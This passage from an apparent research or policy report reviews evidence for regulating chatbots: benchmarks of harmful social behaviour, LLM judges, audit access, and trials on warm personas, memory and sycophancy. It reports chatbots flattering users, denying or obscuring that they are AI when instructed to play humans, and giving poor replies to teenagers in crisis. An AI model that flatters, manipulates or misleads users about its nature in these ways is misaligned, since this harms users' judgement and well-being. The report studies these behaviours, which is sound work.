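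Among the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok 4.7 did best, with violations in 13.8% of the checks. The rate was 19.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Huang and colleagues selected messages that older models had handled badly, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing models and are not the rates an ordinary user would encounter.

Most of the benchmark covers only the first reply. In a further experiment with a simulated user, 46% of the behaviours absent from the first reply appeared within the next three exchanges. The researchers also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations, kept private so that companies cannot train on them. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more often in the longer conversations.

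Huang and colleagues say the benchmark measures precursors of harm rather than harm itself. It also omits parts of their design code, such as limits on notifications, because a chatbot's replies don't show whether it follows them.

#### Whether a chatbot admits to being an AI

One of the most common violations in *EUDAIMONIA* is failing to make clear that the chatbot is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a real person. Models failed in 63% of relevant checks on average, and even Grok 4.7 failed in 53%.

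In *Disclosure by Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked models directly whether they were human or AI in 7,000 text tests and 42,000 voice tests. The models often answered honestly under ordinary instructions. They did so much less often when told to play a human character, such as a woman called Jane, and hardly ever under some instructions that forbade them to say they were AI.

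The two tests define disclosure differently. Gausen and colleagues accept "yes" as an answer to "Are you my girlfriend?" because they regard it as a question about a role the chatbot is playing. A companion chatbot could meet their standard and still fail the one in *EUDAIMONIA*. New York forbids a chatbot to suggest that it is human, even when nobody has asked, so a test based only on direct questions would miss some breaches.

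The effect of the instructions also shows why regulators should test companion apps directly. The company writes the character's hidden instructions, so a good result for the underlying model is weak evidence of how the character behaves. Anyone with an account can ask the character whether it is human.

### Checking the graders

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies, so most large tests use a language model to grade them. Researchers check the model's grades against human grades for a sample of the same replies.

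The judge, Gemini 3, does well when the question is simple. In the study of children's ages, two researchers independently labelled a third of the conversations, noting for example whether the chatbot had blocked the user, and they agreed almost perfectly. Gemini 3 matched their final labels 94% of the time.

Social behaviour is harder to grade. Huang and colleagues had pairs of people grade 180 replies, 20 for each behaviour, and the two people agreed on 87% of them. The main AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the human graders 82% of the time, compared with 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For flattery, the people agreed with each other 90% of the time, but the three AI judges agreed with them only 65% to 70% of the time. New York's ban on flattery would therefore be especially hard to enforce with automated grading.

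Agreement with human graders is also a weak test if the humans disagree with each other. In the delusion study, GPT-5 agreed with each of the two research assistants more than they agreed with each other. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that better training for the human graders might help. A shorter list of behaviours that do not overlap might also help.

The choice of judge affects the scores much more than the ranking. All three judges in *EUDAIMONIA* put Grok 4.7 first and GPT-6 Astra second, and their full rankings were nearly identical. But for the same replies from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6 found violations in 19.5% of checks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 19.2% and GPT-5.4 in 26.0%. If a law set a limit of 20%, GPT-6 Astra would fail only when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

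A judge may also favour models from its own company. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 might be lenient towards other Claude models by a few percentage points, which is too little to change the broad ranking but could affect whether a product near a legal limit passes. A regulator could reasonably use such a benchmark to compare products, or to see whether a new release is worse than the last. Any fixed limit would have to specify the judge and the grading instructions, and someone would have to recheck both whenever the judge was updated.

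### What only the company can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues made an early case that all these methods examine too little. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. They argue that auditors should also have access to the model's workings, such as its weights and internal activity, and to information about how the company trained and deployed it, including data, documents and internal test results.

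For emotional and relational harm, the company's information is probably the more valuable of the two.

| What the company holds | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Usage logs | How often a behaviour occurs in real conversations, and which users spend hours a day in them |
| Product experiments | Whether people used the chatbot differently, or fared worse, when a feature was on |
| Training objectives | Whether the company rewarded the model for keeping people talking |
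| Release and routing records | Which users received which version, and when |
| Error rates of filters and age prediction | How many children or people in crisis the safeguards miss |
| Incident reports and staff decisions | What the company knew about harm and how it responded |

Product experiments matter most for deciding whether to ban a feature, because outsiders can't turn a feature on for some users of the real product and off for others. But if the company records only how long people stay, an experiment won't show whether they became lonelier. Regulators might also need to require a measure of well-being.

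Access to training objectives would help enforce New York's clause on engagement and safety guardrails, because a company's documents might show that it knowingly rewarded the model for longer conversations.

Steel and colleagues describe a decision at OpenAI that no test with an invented account could have uncovered. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT months earlier, and about a dozen employees had reviewed the account. Some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold for doing so.

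Companies disclose little of this voluntarily. Steel and colleagues found that none of the four companies they studied publishes data on incidents in its consumer app or the error rates of its age prediction. Meta and Google have released safety filters for other developers but do not say whether their own chatbots use them. Only Anthropic reports running a named set of filters in its product.

Chat logs record what people typed but not whether they stopped seeing friends, so researchers would still need to survey users or follow them over time. The logs also contain some of the most private things people write, so an auditor would need to strictly limit who could read them, and could often use totals instead of individual conversations.

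### Whether the model's workings would reveal more

A researcher with access to a model's workings can study its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. In principle, this could help determine whether a chatbot that claims to be talking to an adult has simply mistaken a child's age. If the activations consistently indicated a young child, a simple error would be less likely. Access to the weights also lets auditors retrain the model or attack it more effectively to test how easily its safeguards fail.

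Many of the features, such as login streaks, notification schedules and stored memories, belong to software outside the model, so the model's activations can't be used to measure them. The activations also can't show whether a user has become dependent, because dependence is a fact about the user.

Interpretability tools, which are used to study how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour, are also still unreliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that the team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line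 of defence. If researchers with full access to a model don't rely mainly on these tools, a regulator shouldn't either.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have recently given outside evaluators inside access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what employees have. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

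OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These arrangements could overcome a basic weakness of outside audits, because someone inside the company can learn which records exist and ask for them. They may not produce evidence about emotional harm, though, because METR and Apollo Research are best known for testing dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour, which takes different skills from studying lonely users. The agreements are also voluntary and cover only two makers of general-purpose chatbots, so they provide no evidence about Replika or Linky.

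The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while these evaluators depend on an agreement with the company they examine. A legislature could narrow that gap by giving a regulator the right to appoint evaluators and obtain specific records, such as the results of every experiment on a memory or notification feature.

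Regulators would still need ordinary accounts to check what the companies told them. If a company reported that its age prediction identifies 95% of children, testers could open accounts, use them as children would, and count how many get the restricted version. The company would not know which accounts were tests, and the testers would see the same product as everyone else.

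## Whether a humanlike persona predicts harm

A tester with an ordinary account can check whether a chatbot claims to have feelings or tells users that it missed them, but researchers have to study users to learn whether that persona harms them. They have studied the effects of personas more than those of memory, notifications or hidden ranking. Several teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, so that lonely people's preference for warm ones cannot distort the results.

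These experiments mostly measure attachment, such as whether people feel understood by the chatbot, rely on it or are sad when the conversations stop. Attachment may lead to harm, but people also get attached to friends, pets and characters in novels. Few of the studies could have detected clinical harm, such as depression, psychosis or self-harm.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment. The team recruited 2,028 UK adults, a census-representative sample, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

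The researchers varied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and signs that the chatbot is invested in the user. This is close to what lawmakers mean by a humanlike persona. To control it, the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the activations of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, as it processed text. They made five versions of the chatbot by multiplying the vector by +1 (the warmest), +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 (the coldest).

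Users can talk a chatbot out of following written instructions, though these would have been simpler to use than steering. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through, the steered model's score for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models that relied on instructions.

The study also randomized whether each participant discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table shows the average for the two warm versions minus the average for the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

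| Outcome | What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| Likeability | How much they liked it | +5.44 |
| Helpfulness | How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Reliance | Wanting to discuss problems between sessions; using its advice or information | +2.71 |
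| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Future companionship | Likelihood of seeking it from an AI | +5.83 |
| Friend or tool | How much the chatbot seemed like a friend | +14.48 |

People liked the warm chatbots more but didn't find them more useful. The cold chatbots were designed to be cold, so making an ordinary chatbot less warm would probably have smaller effects.

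Liking and attachment then moved in different directions. Warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Separation distress rose in every group, and slightly faster with a warm chatbot. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, participants came to feel less understood.

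Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research, between liking something and wanting it. They found that 23.0% of participants liked the chatbot less as the month went on but were sadder to leave it, which they call a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies rates of about 25% with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one, so most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The gap was wider between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot (roughly 27%) and people who discussed policy with a cold one (roughly 18%).

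"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of two trends, so it can include people whose ratings barely moved. It also relies on a single question about sadness to measure wanting.

The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could leave or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the others. But the warm chatbots did not, on average, receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

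#### Effects on health

Participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. A warm persona had no discernible effect on either. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect over the month was probably very small.

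An average can still hide rare harm. Suppose a warm persona made one person in a thousand seriously ill, lowering that person's score by two standard deviations. The average would fall by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little to notice. About 800 people in the month-long study had a warm chatbot, so the researchers would have expected fewer than one such case.

The topic of conversation affected health slightly more than the persona did. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, though they did not randomly assign people to the one-session group.

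*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as harmful if people end up worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Here, the cold chatbots can stand in for a different design, and comparison with them shows more attachment but no loss of health. The one-session group is a rough substitute for having no companion, and comparison with it shows no loss of emotional health, even among people who discussed personal matters.

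Knox and colleagues also count deception as a harm in itself. By that standard, the warm personas look worse because they raised participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.93 points. A single session had no such effect a month later.

### What memory added to the persona

In the memory condition, another model summarised each participant's earlier conversations, and the researchers gave these summaries to the chatbot with instructions to use them. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember previous conversations, participants gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it.

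But memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues say that it improved some markers of relational health but that most of its effects were null. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (+2.98 points) and AI seem more conscious (+4.53 points), but the persona had much larger effects on both.

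One reason may be that users can mistake a warm manner for memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher on seeming to remember than those without one. A company could therefore switch off memory, as New York's law encourages, and still leave users feeling that the chatbot knows them.

### Why the warmest chatbot did not produce the most attachment

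Attachment, engagement, the sense that the chatbot was a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at +0.5, the moderately warm version. The +1 version scored lower on all of these, perhaps because a machine that shows so much emotion puts people off. Kirk and colleagues tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and +1.

A rule against extreme personas would not cover this peak. It could increase attachment if a company responded by toning down a chatbot from +1 to +0.5. New York's law avoids that problem by forbidding even a mild suggestion that the chatbot has feelings.

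Ordinary products may already be close to the peak. Among 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, newer models tended to score higher, and the median 2025 model's score corresponded to a strength of about +0.28. Another model graded these scores from single replies, and models released since then may score higher or lower.

Unlike some other outcomes, the belief that AI is truly conscious rose steadily with the strength of the persona, so a legislature worried mainly about deception would have a better reason to target the products with the strongest personas.

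The steering vector also changed more than the persona. In separate tests over a slightly wider range of strengths, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, so some of the attachment may have come from flattery. The experiment also cannot show which part of the persona mattered, because jokes, claims of emotion and interest in the user all increased together. A legislature would need to know which part mattered to decide whether to ban the word "I" or only claims of love.

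Research on individual humanlike cues also leaves open whether a humanlike persona predicts harm. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of text chatbots in which such cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, including trust and rapport. The effect varied with the kind of cue and the task. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 ethics studies and found little empirical work connecting such effects to specific advice on design or regulation.

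### Trials of Replika and ChatGPT

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships.

This null result rules out less than Kirk and colleagues' does. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one. The trial also compared the whole product with word games, so it would not have shown whether the persona caused any effect.

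Guingrich and Graziano did find that Replika users who most wanted company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. They conclude that wanting to connect leads people to humanise the chatbot, which then affects their social lives.

"Impact" here means the distance from a neutral answer in either direction, so this result doesn't show that a persona harms needy users. Someone who thought Replika had helped a friendship a lot gets the same score as someone who thought it had done equal damage. The trial also did not assign people to see the chatbot as more or less humanlike, so people who take chatbots seriously might simply report larger effects of every kind.

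In an earlier experiment that Guingrich and Graziano cite, people who had been told they would probably end up alone attributed more of a mind to machines. But chronic loneliness can also make people distrustful and less willing to engage. Guingrich and Graziano therefore measured loneliness separately from the desire for company, and their explanation relies on the desire for company. A regulator who looked only for users with high loneliness scores could misidentify those most at risk.

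In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. These assignments made little difference to loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four.

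Heavy use might have made people lonelier, or lonely people might have used the chatbot more. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because participants chose how long to talk and there was no group without a chatbot. JCOTS cites the trial for the claim that long engagement makes harms such as delusional spirals more likely. That goes beyond the evidence, because delusions were not among the trial's four outcomes.

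### Flattery without a change in tone

If flattery explains part of the persona's effect, it should matter even when the chatbot's tone stays the same. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. Both had the same instructions on tone and style.

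This research consisted of five studies with 3,075 participants in total, though JCOTS describes it as an experiment on 3,000 people. The two findings that JCOTS reports come from different studies. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot once and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood. The researchers did not observe any such conversation.

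The other finding comes from a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom used no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

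Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap between the two statistically accounted for much of their lower satisfaction. They did not spend less time with other people, so the trial does not show that flattery isolates anyone. They also did not become less intellectually humble or feel significantly less understood by other people.

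The effect appeared even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. The instructions on tone also did not differ, which suggests that a company could remove a chatbot's name, avatar and claims of emotion and still affect users' relationships if the chatbot kept agreeing with them. Users may not welcome a chatbot that agrees with them less. When 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

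### What harmed users and Reddit posts can show

Experiments of this kind give people only small, safe amounts of chatbot use. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long study each talked to the chatbot for at most about three and a half hours in total. The 19 harmed users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* averaged over 20,000 messages each in their logs. A month of short chats may be weak evidence about the effects of such heavy use.

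According to JCOTS, the researchers found four chatbot behaviours that contributed to the harm these users reported. Only one belongs to the persona: falsely claiming to be sentient and to love the user back. The others were constant sycophancy, addictive spirals of engagement and dangerous replies in a crisis. Because all four occurred in the same logs, the study can't separate the persona's contribution from the rest. A chatbot that says it loves a user may strengthen a delusion, but a user who already believes the chatbot is alive will also steer the conversation towards love and sentience.

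Reddit posts come from many more people but give less detail about each. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven communities about AI companions. They used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between a person and a companion, assign each companion a role and check for six signs of behavioural addiction.

Friends made up 36% of the roles and romantic partners 31%. Soulmates and romantic partners were more often associated with lasting changes in the user's mood and routines. But disruption to daily life, including damage to relationships and work, was most common with coaches, appearing in 25% of exchanges, compared with 19% for guardians and 17% for friends. A rule aimed at chatbots that act as girlfriends would not cover coaches.

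Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless suggest stricter rules for high-risk roles such as romantic companions. Their results support this if the concern is strong attachment, but not if it is disruption to people's lives. They also took the roles from users' descriptions. Many people themselves turn a general-purpose chatbot into a friend or coach, so a regulator could not identify the role from the options a product lists.

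These percentages are not rates of addiction, because people post when something remarkable happens and the researchers included posts from the Character.AI community only if they were popular. The definition of a sign was also broad. The researchers saw two signs of addiction in one user who sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was then blushing and distracted at work. When human annotators checked a small sample, the model's labels for addiction signs were 80% accurate.

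### How companion chatbots handle a teenager in crisis

Companion and general-purpose chatbots differ most clearly in how they respond when a user is in danger. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion and 10 general-purpose chatbots. A researcher posed as a teenager in three scenarios, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

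| Chatbot's response | General-purpose (30 conversations) | Companion (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Empathetic | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The companion chatbots were worse than the general-purpose ones even at empathy, which is supposed to be their strength, so it is doubtful that too much warmth caused the failures. The two groups also differ in many other ways. All 10 general-purpose chatbots had a published policy on self-harm, compared with 7 of the 15 companions. The general-purpose chatbots also had far more visitors, and their makers may have had more money to spend on safety.

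The researchers analysed the data between March and July 2025, so current products may do better or worse. The teenagers were fictional, so the test measured the quality of replies, not their effects on real teenagers. Still, a poor reply to a suicidal teenager is much closer to clinical harm than a high attachment score is.

### What users gain from a warm persona

People also benefit from these chatbots, at least for a while. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people were in a slightly better mood after talking to warm chatbots than to cold ones, though the advantage shrank over the month. Agarwal and colleagues used a model to identify 11,245 statements of benefit and 10,852 of harm in the Reddit posts. Emotional support was the most widespread benefit across roles.

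JCOTS cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, depression and anxiety, but most were small and lasted only days or weeks. In research on chatbots trained to treat mental illness, symptoms had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. A user's mood on the first evening or at the end of a study is therefore weak evidence of lasting benefit or harm.

A very cold persona has drawbacks too. Among participants who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' study, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

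### How well the persona works as a proxy

Of the three conditions for a proxy, a humanlike persona best meets the first, which is that the feature is present where there is harm. It appears in the harmed users' logs, and most of the bad replies in the crisis test came from products that sell a relationship.

The crisis test also gives a rough estimate of how well a strong persona predicts inappropriate responses, if the companion label stands in for a strong persona. Companions produced 35 of the 40 responses that the paediatricians did not consider appropriate, a sensitivity of 87.5%. General-purpose chatbots produced 25 of the 35 appropriate ones, a specificity of 71%. Those figures would justify inspecting companions first. They are much less useful for deciding which general-purpose chatbot to inspect, and most people who seek emotional support from AI use general-purpose chatbots.

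The second condition is that a feature should be absent where there is no harm. A humanlike persona meets this condition poorly because nearly every chatbot has one to some degree. Measuring the persona's strength helps only partly, since attachment rises and then falls as the persona gets stronger. A score that ranked products from least to most humanlike would put some of the products users get most attached to in the middle.

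The third claim is that removing the feature reduces harm. Kirk and colleagues provide good evidence that a colder manner reduces attachment, but no evidence that it improves health over a month. Whether that reduction justifies a ban depends on whether lawmakers regard attachment to a chatbot as a harm in itself. They would also have to consider that removing a persona can distress users who are already attached.

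Most persona rules protect minors, but the studies by Kirk and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano both recruited only adults. Teenagers may become attached more easily, or the curve may peak at a different strength for them. Giving thousands of 14-year-olds a chatbot designed to make them dependent would be unethical. With parents' consent, however, researchers could give teenagers who already use a chatbot a less relationship-seeking version and follow their health for longer than a month.

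Regulators can directly test how chatbots reply in a crisis, so they don't need to use persona as a proxy. Brewster and colleagues tested each chatbot with three conversations, and an inspector could run a larger version of that test on every major product.

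## Whether memory across conversations predicts harm

In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, memory affected attachment much less than persona did. But memory might also harm people by leading a chatbot to agree with them more as it collects their opinions, carry a delusion from one day to the next, or expose private facts. Researchers have good evidence that memory creates privacy risks and can increase sycophancy, but much less evidence that it causes dependence or delusions.

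### How chatbot memory works

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Zweifel-Keegan calls such models "stateless" in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP. Any memory across conversations comes from the app built around the model.

Suppose a user asks for vegetarian recipes on Monday and mentions getting divorced. Software, often another language model, condenses the conversation into short notes, such as "User is vegetarian" and "User is getting divorced", which the app saves. When the user asks for dinner ideas on Friday, the app adds notes to the hidden instructions that the model processes along with the question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that ChatGPT may extract notes after each message and Claude at the end of a session. Many chatbots add the whole set of notes to every new conversation, so the divorce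 can influence the dinner ideas.

ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company launched a list of "saved memories" in April 2024. A year later it added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats without users having to ask ChatGPT to remember something. In June 2026 it began rolling out a version that continually rewrites what ChatGPT remembers and shows users a summary.

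According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users who want to remove a fact should delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but does not delete the source. A temporary chat creates no memories, but users have to choose it before the conversation starts, when they may not yet know they will confide something.

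### Memory and attachment

Memory could plausibly deepen a user's attachment to a chatbot. If the chatbot remembers an exam and asks how it went, it seems to care about the answer, and the user may confide more the next time. But memory can make a chatbot feel more personal without having much effect on the user's life.

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two stress-support chatbots over four weeks, with 30 adults using each. Both chatbots received summaries of earlier conversations. One also received smart ring data, such as sleep, heart rate and activity, with notes on how each day differed from the user's norm, so it could bring up a bad night's sleep that the user had not mentioned.

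In the group with the ring data, 44.4% of participants praised the personalization, compared with 14.3% of the others. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

With 30 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, so the ring data may have had a smaller benefit that the study missed. The researchers also assigned people partly by which flyer they had answered, rather than at random, and one flyer offered the chance to try the ring. Both chatbots remembered conversations, so the study can't show the effect of having memory, and its main outcome was stress rather than dependence. It does suggest that regulators should not treat users' sense that a chatbot "knows" them as a measure of benefit or harm.

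### Memory and sycophancy

Experiments have tested the link between memory and sycophancy more directly. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models personal-advice questions in which the person asking might be in the wrong, and measured how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing. They asked each question with no background, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile.

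The memory profiles increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. But Llama became 25% more sycophantic when given the full history, and 15% more when given invented conversations unrelated to the student. Some of the effect may therefore come from processing a long text rather than from information about the user.

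Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics. The explanations were closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversation history. A model that has recorded someone's politics could present the news from that person's point of view without openly agreeing with them.

#### How notes lose the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Writer, helps explain why memory can be worse than a full transcript. The researchers generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it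 had originally answered correctly.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question again, with no history | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which often records the user's mistaken belief in the notes but leaves out the assistant's objections. The notes moved models towards whatever the user had said, whether or not it was true. When the simulated user accepted the assistant's correction, the rate for Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user had been right, the notes led models to correct 72% to 87% of their own wrong answers to moral questions.

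These are memory systems that companies can add to their own products, so the figures do not describe ChatGPT's built-in memory. But the design of the memory matters a great deal, since with the same model and conversations, Mem0's rate on moral questions was more than twice Zep's.

#### Fixes and what they cost

Pulipaka and colleagues report more alarming results from a test of 18 models. The median model failed 97.8% of the sycophancy scenarios, and GPT-5.2, the best performer, failed 59%. Ordinary users would see a much lower rate, because the researchers used a search procedure to find scenarios that provoked failures and counted a scenario as failed if even one of three replies was sycophantic.

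The test is more useful for comparing remedies. When models received only the notes that closely matched the question, the strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But it also raised failures on questions where memory should have helped from 20% to 97%, which made it little different from switching memory off.

Telling the model to be careful has a similar drawback. In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this instruction helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but reduced its performance by 13% to 21% on questions that called for personalization. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made its answers worse.

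Pulipaka and colleagues used software to refine instructions that told models to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's opinions as facts. These instructions reduced sycophancy and harmed useful recall less than a general instruction to ignore memories did. A company can therefore reduce the sycophancy that memory causes without removing memory, but a rule based only on whether a product has memory gives companies no reason to do so.

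### Memory and delusion

The theory that memory reinforces delusions extends the argument about sycophancy. *Technological folie à deux (2025)* describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot affirms a user's belief, the user returns with a stronger version of it, and the growing conversation makes the next affirmation more likely. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The paper illustrates the loop with simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot.

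*The Dynamics of Delusion (2026)* models how false beliefs pass between people and chatbots in conversation. It found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies sustained delusional content more than any other influence, and substantially more than its tendency to mirror the user.

Memory could extend that consistency across weeks. If an app saves the note "User has discovered a new law of physics", every later conversation starts from that claim. If the extraction step also drops the chatbot's objections, as it often did in tests by Bensal and colleagues, the app would keep the delusion without the chatbot's doubts about it. This is plausible, but neither paper on delusions compared users with memory switched on and off.

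A delusion can also grow without memory across conversations. Jain and colleagues cite the case of a ChatGPT user who became convinced over a 300-hour conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. The text of that conversation alone could have been enough to sustain his beliefs.

### What ChatGPT's memory contained

The best-documented risk is exposure of private facts. Two teams studied memories that ChatGPT had saved for real users, using copies of those users' data. European law gives people a right to such copies, and ChatGPT also lets users download their history.

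*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected data from 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined health information in data that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026.

| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Users with saved memories | 65 of 80 | 766 of 1,057 |
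| Memory entries | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Saved without an explicit request | 96% | 95% |
| Main finding on content | 28% contained personal data; 52% contained psychological information | 41% contained health-related information |

Both teams searched the preceding messages for phrases such as "remember this" to determine whether the user had requested each update. They may have missed a few unusual requests, but not enough to change the result. OpenAI still describes saved memories on one help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", but acknowledges on another that ChatGPT also saves details it treats as useful.

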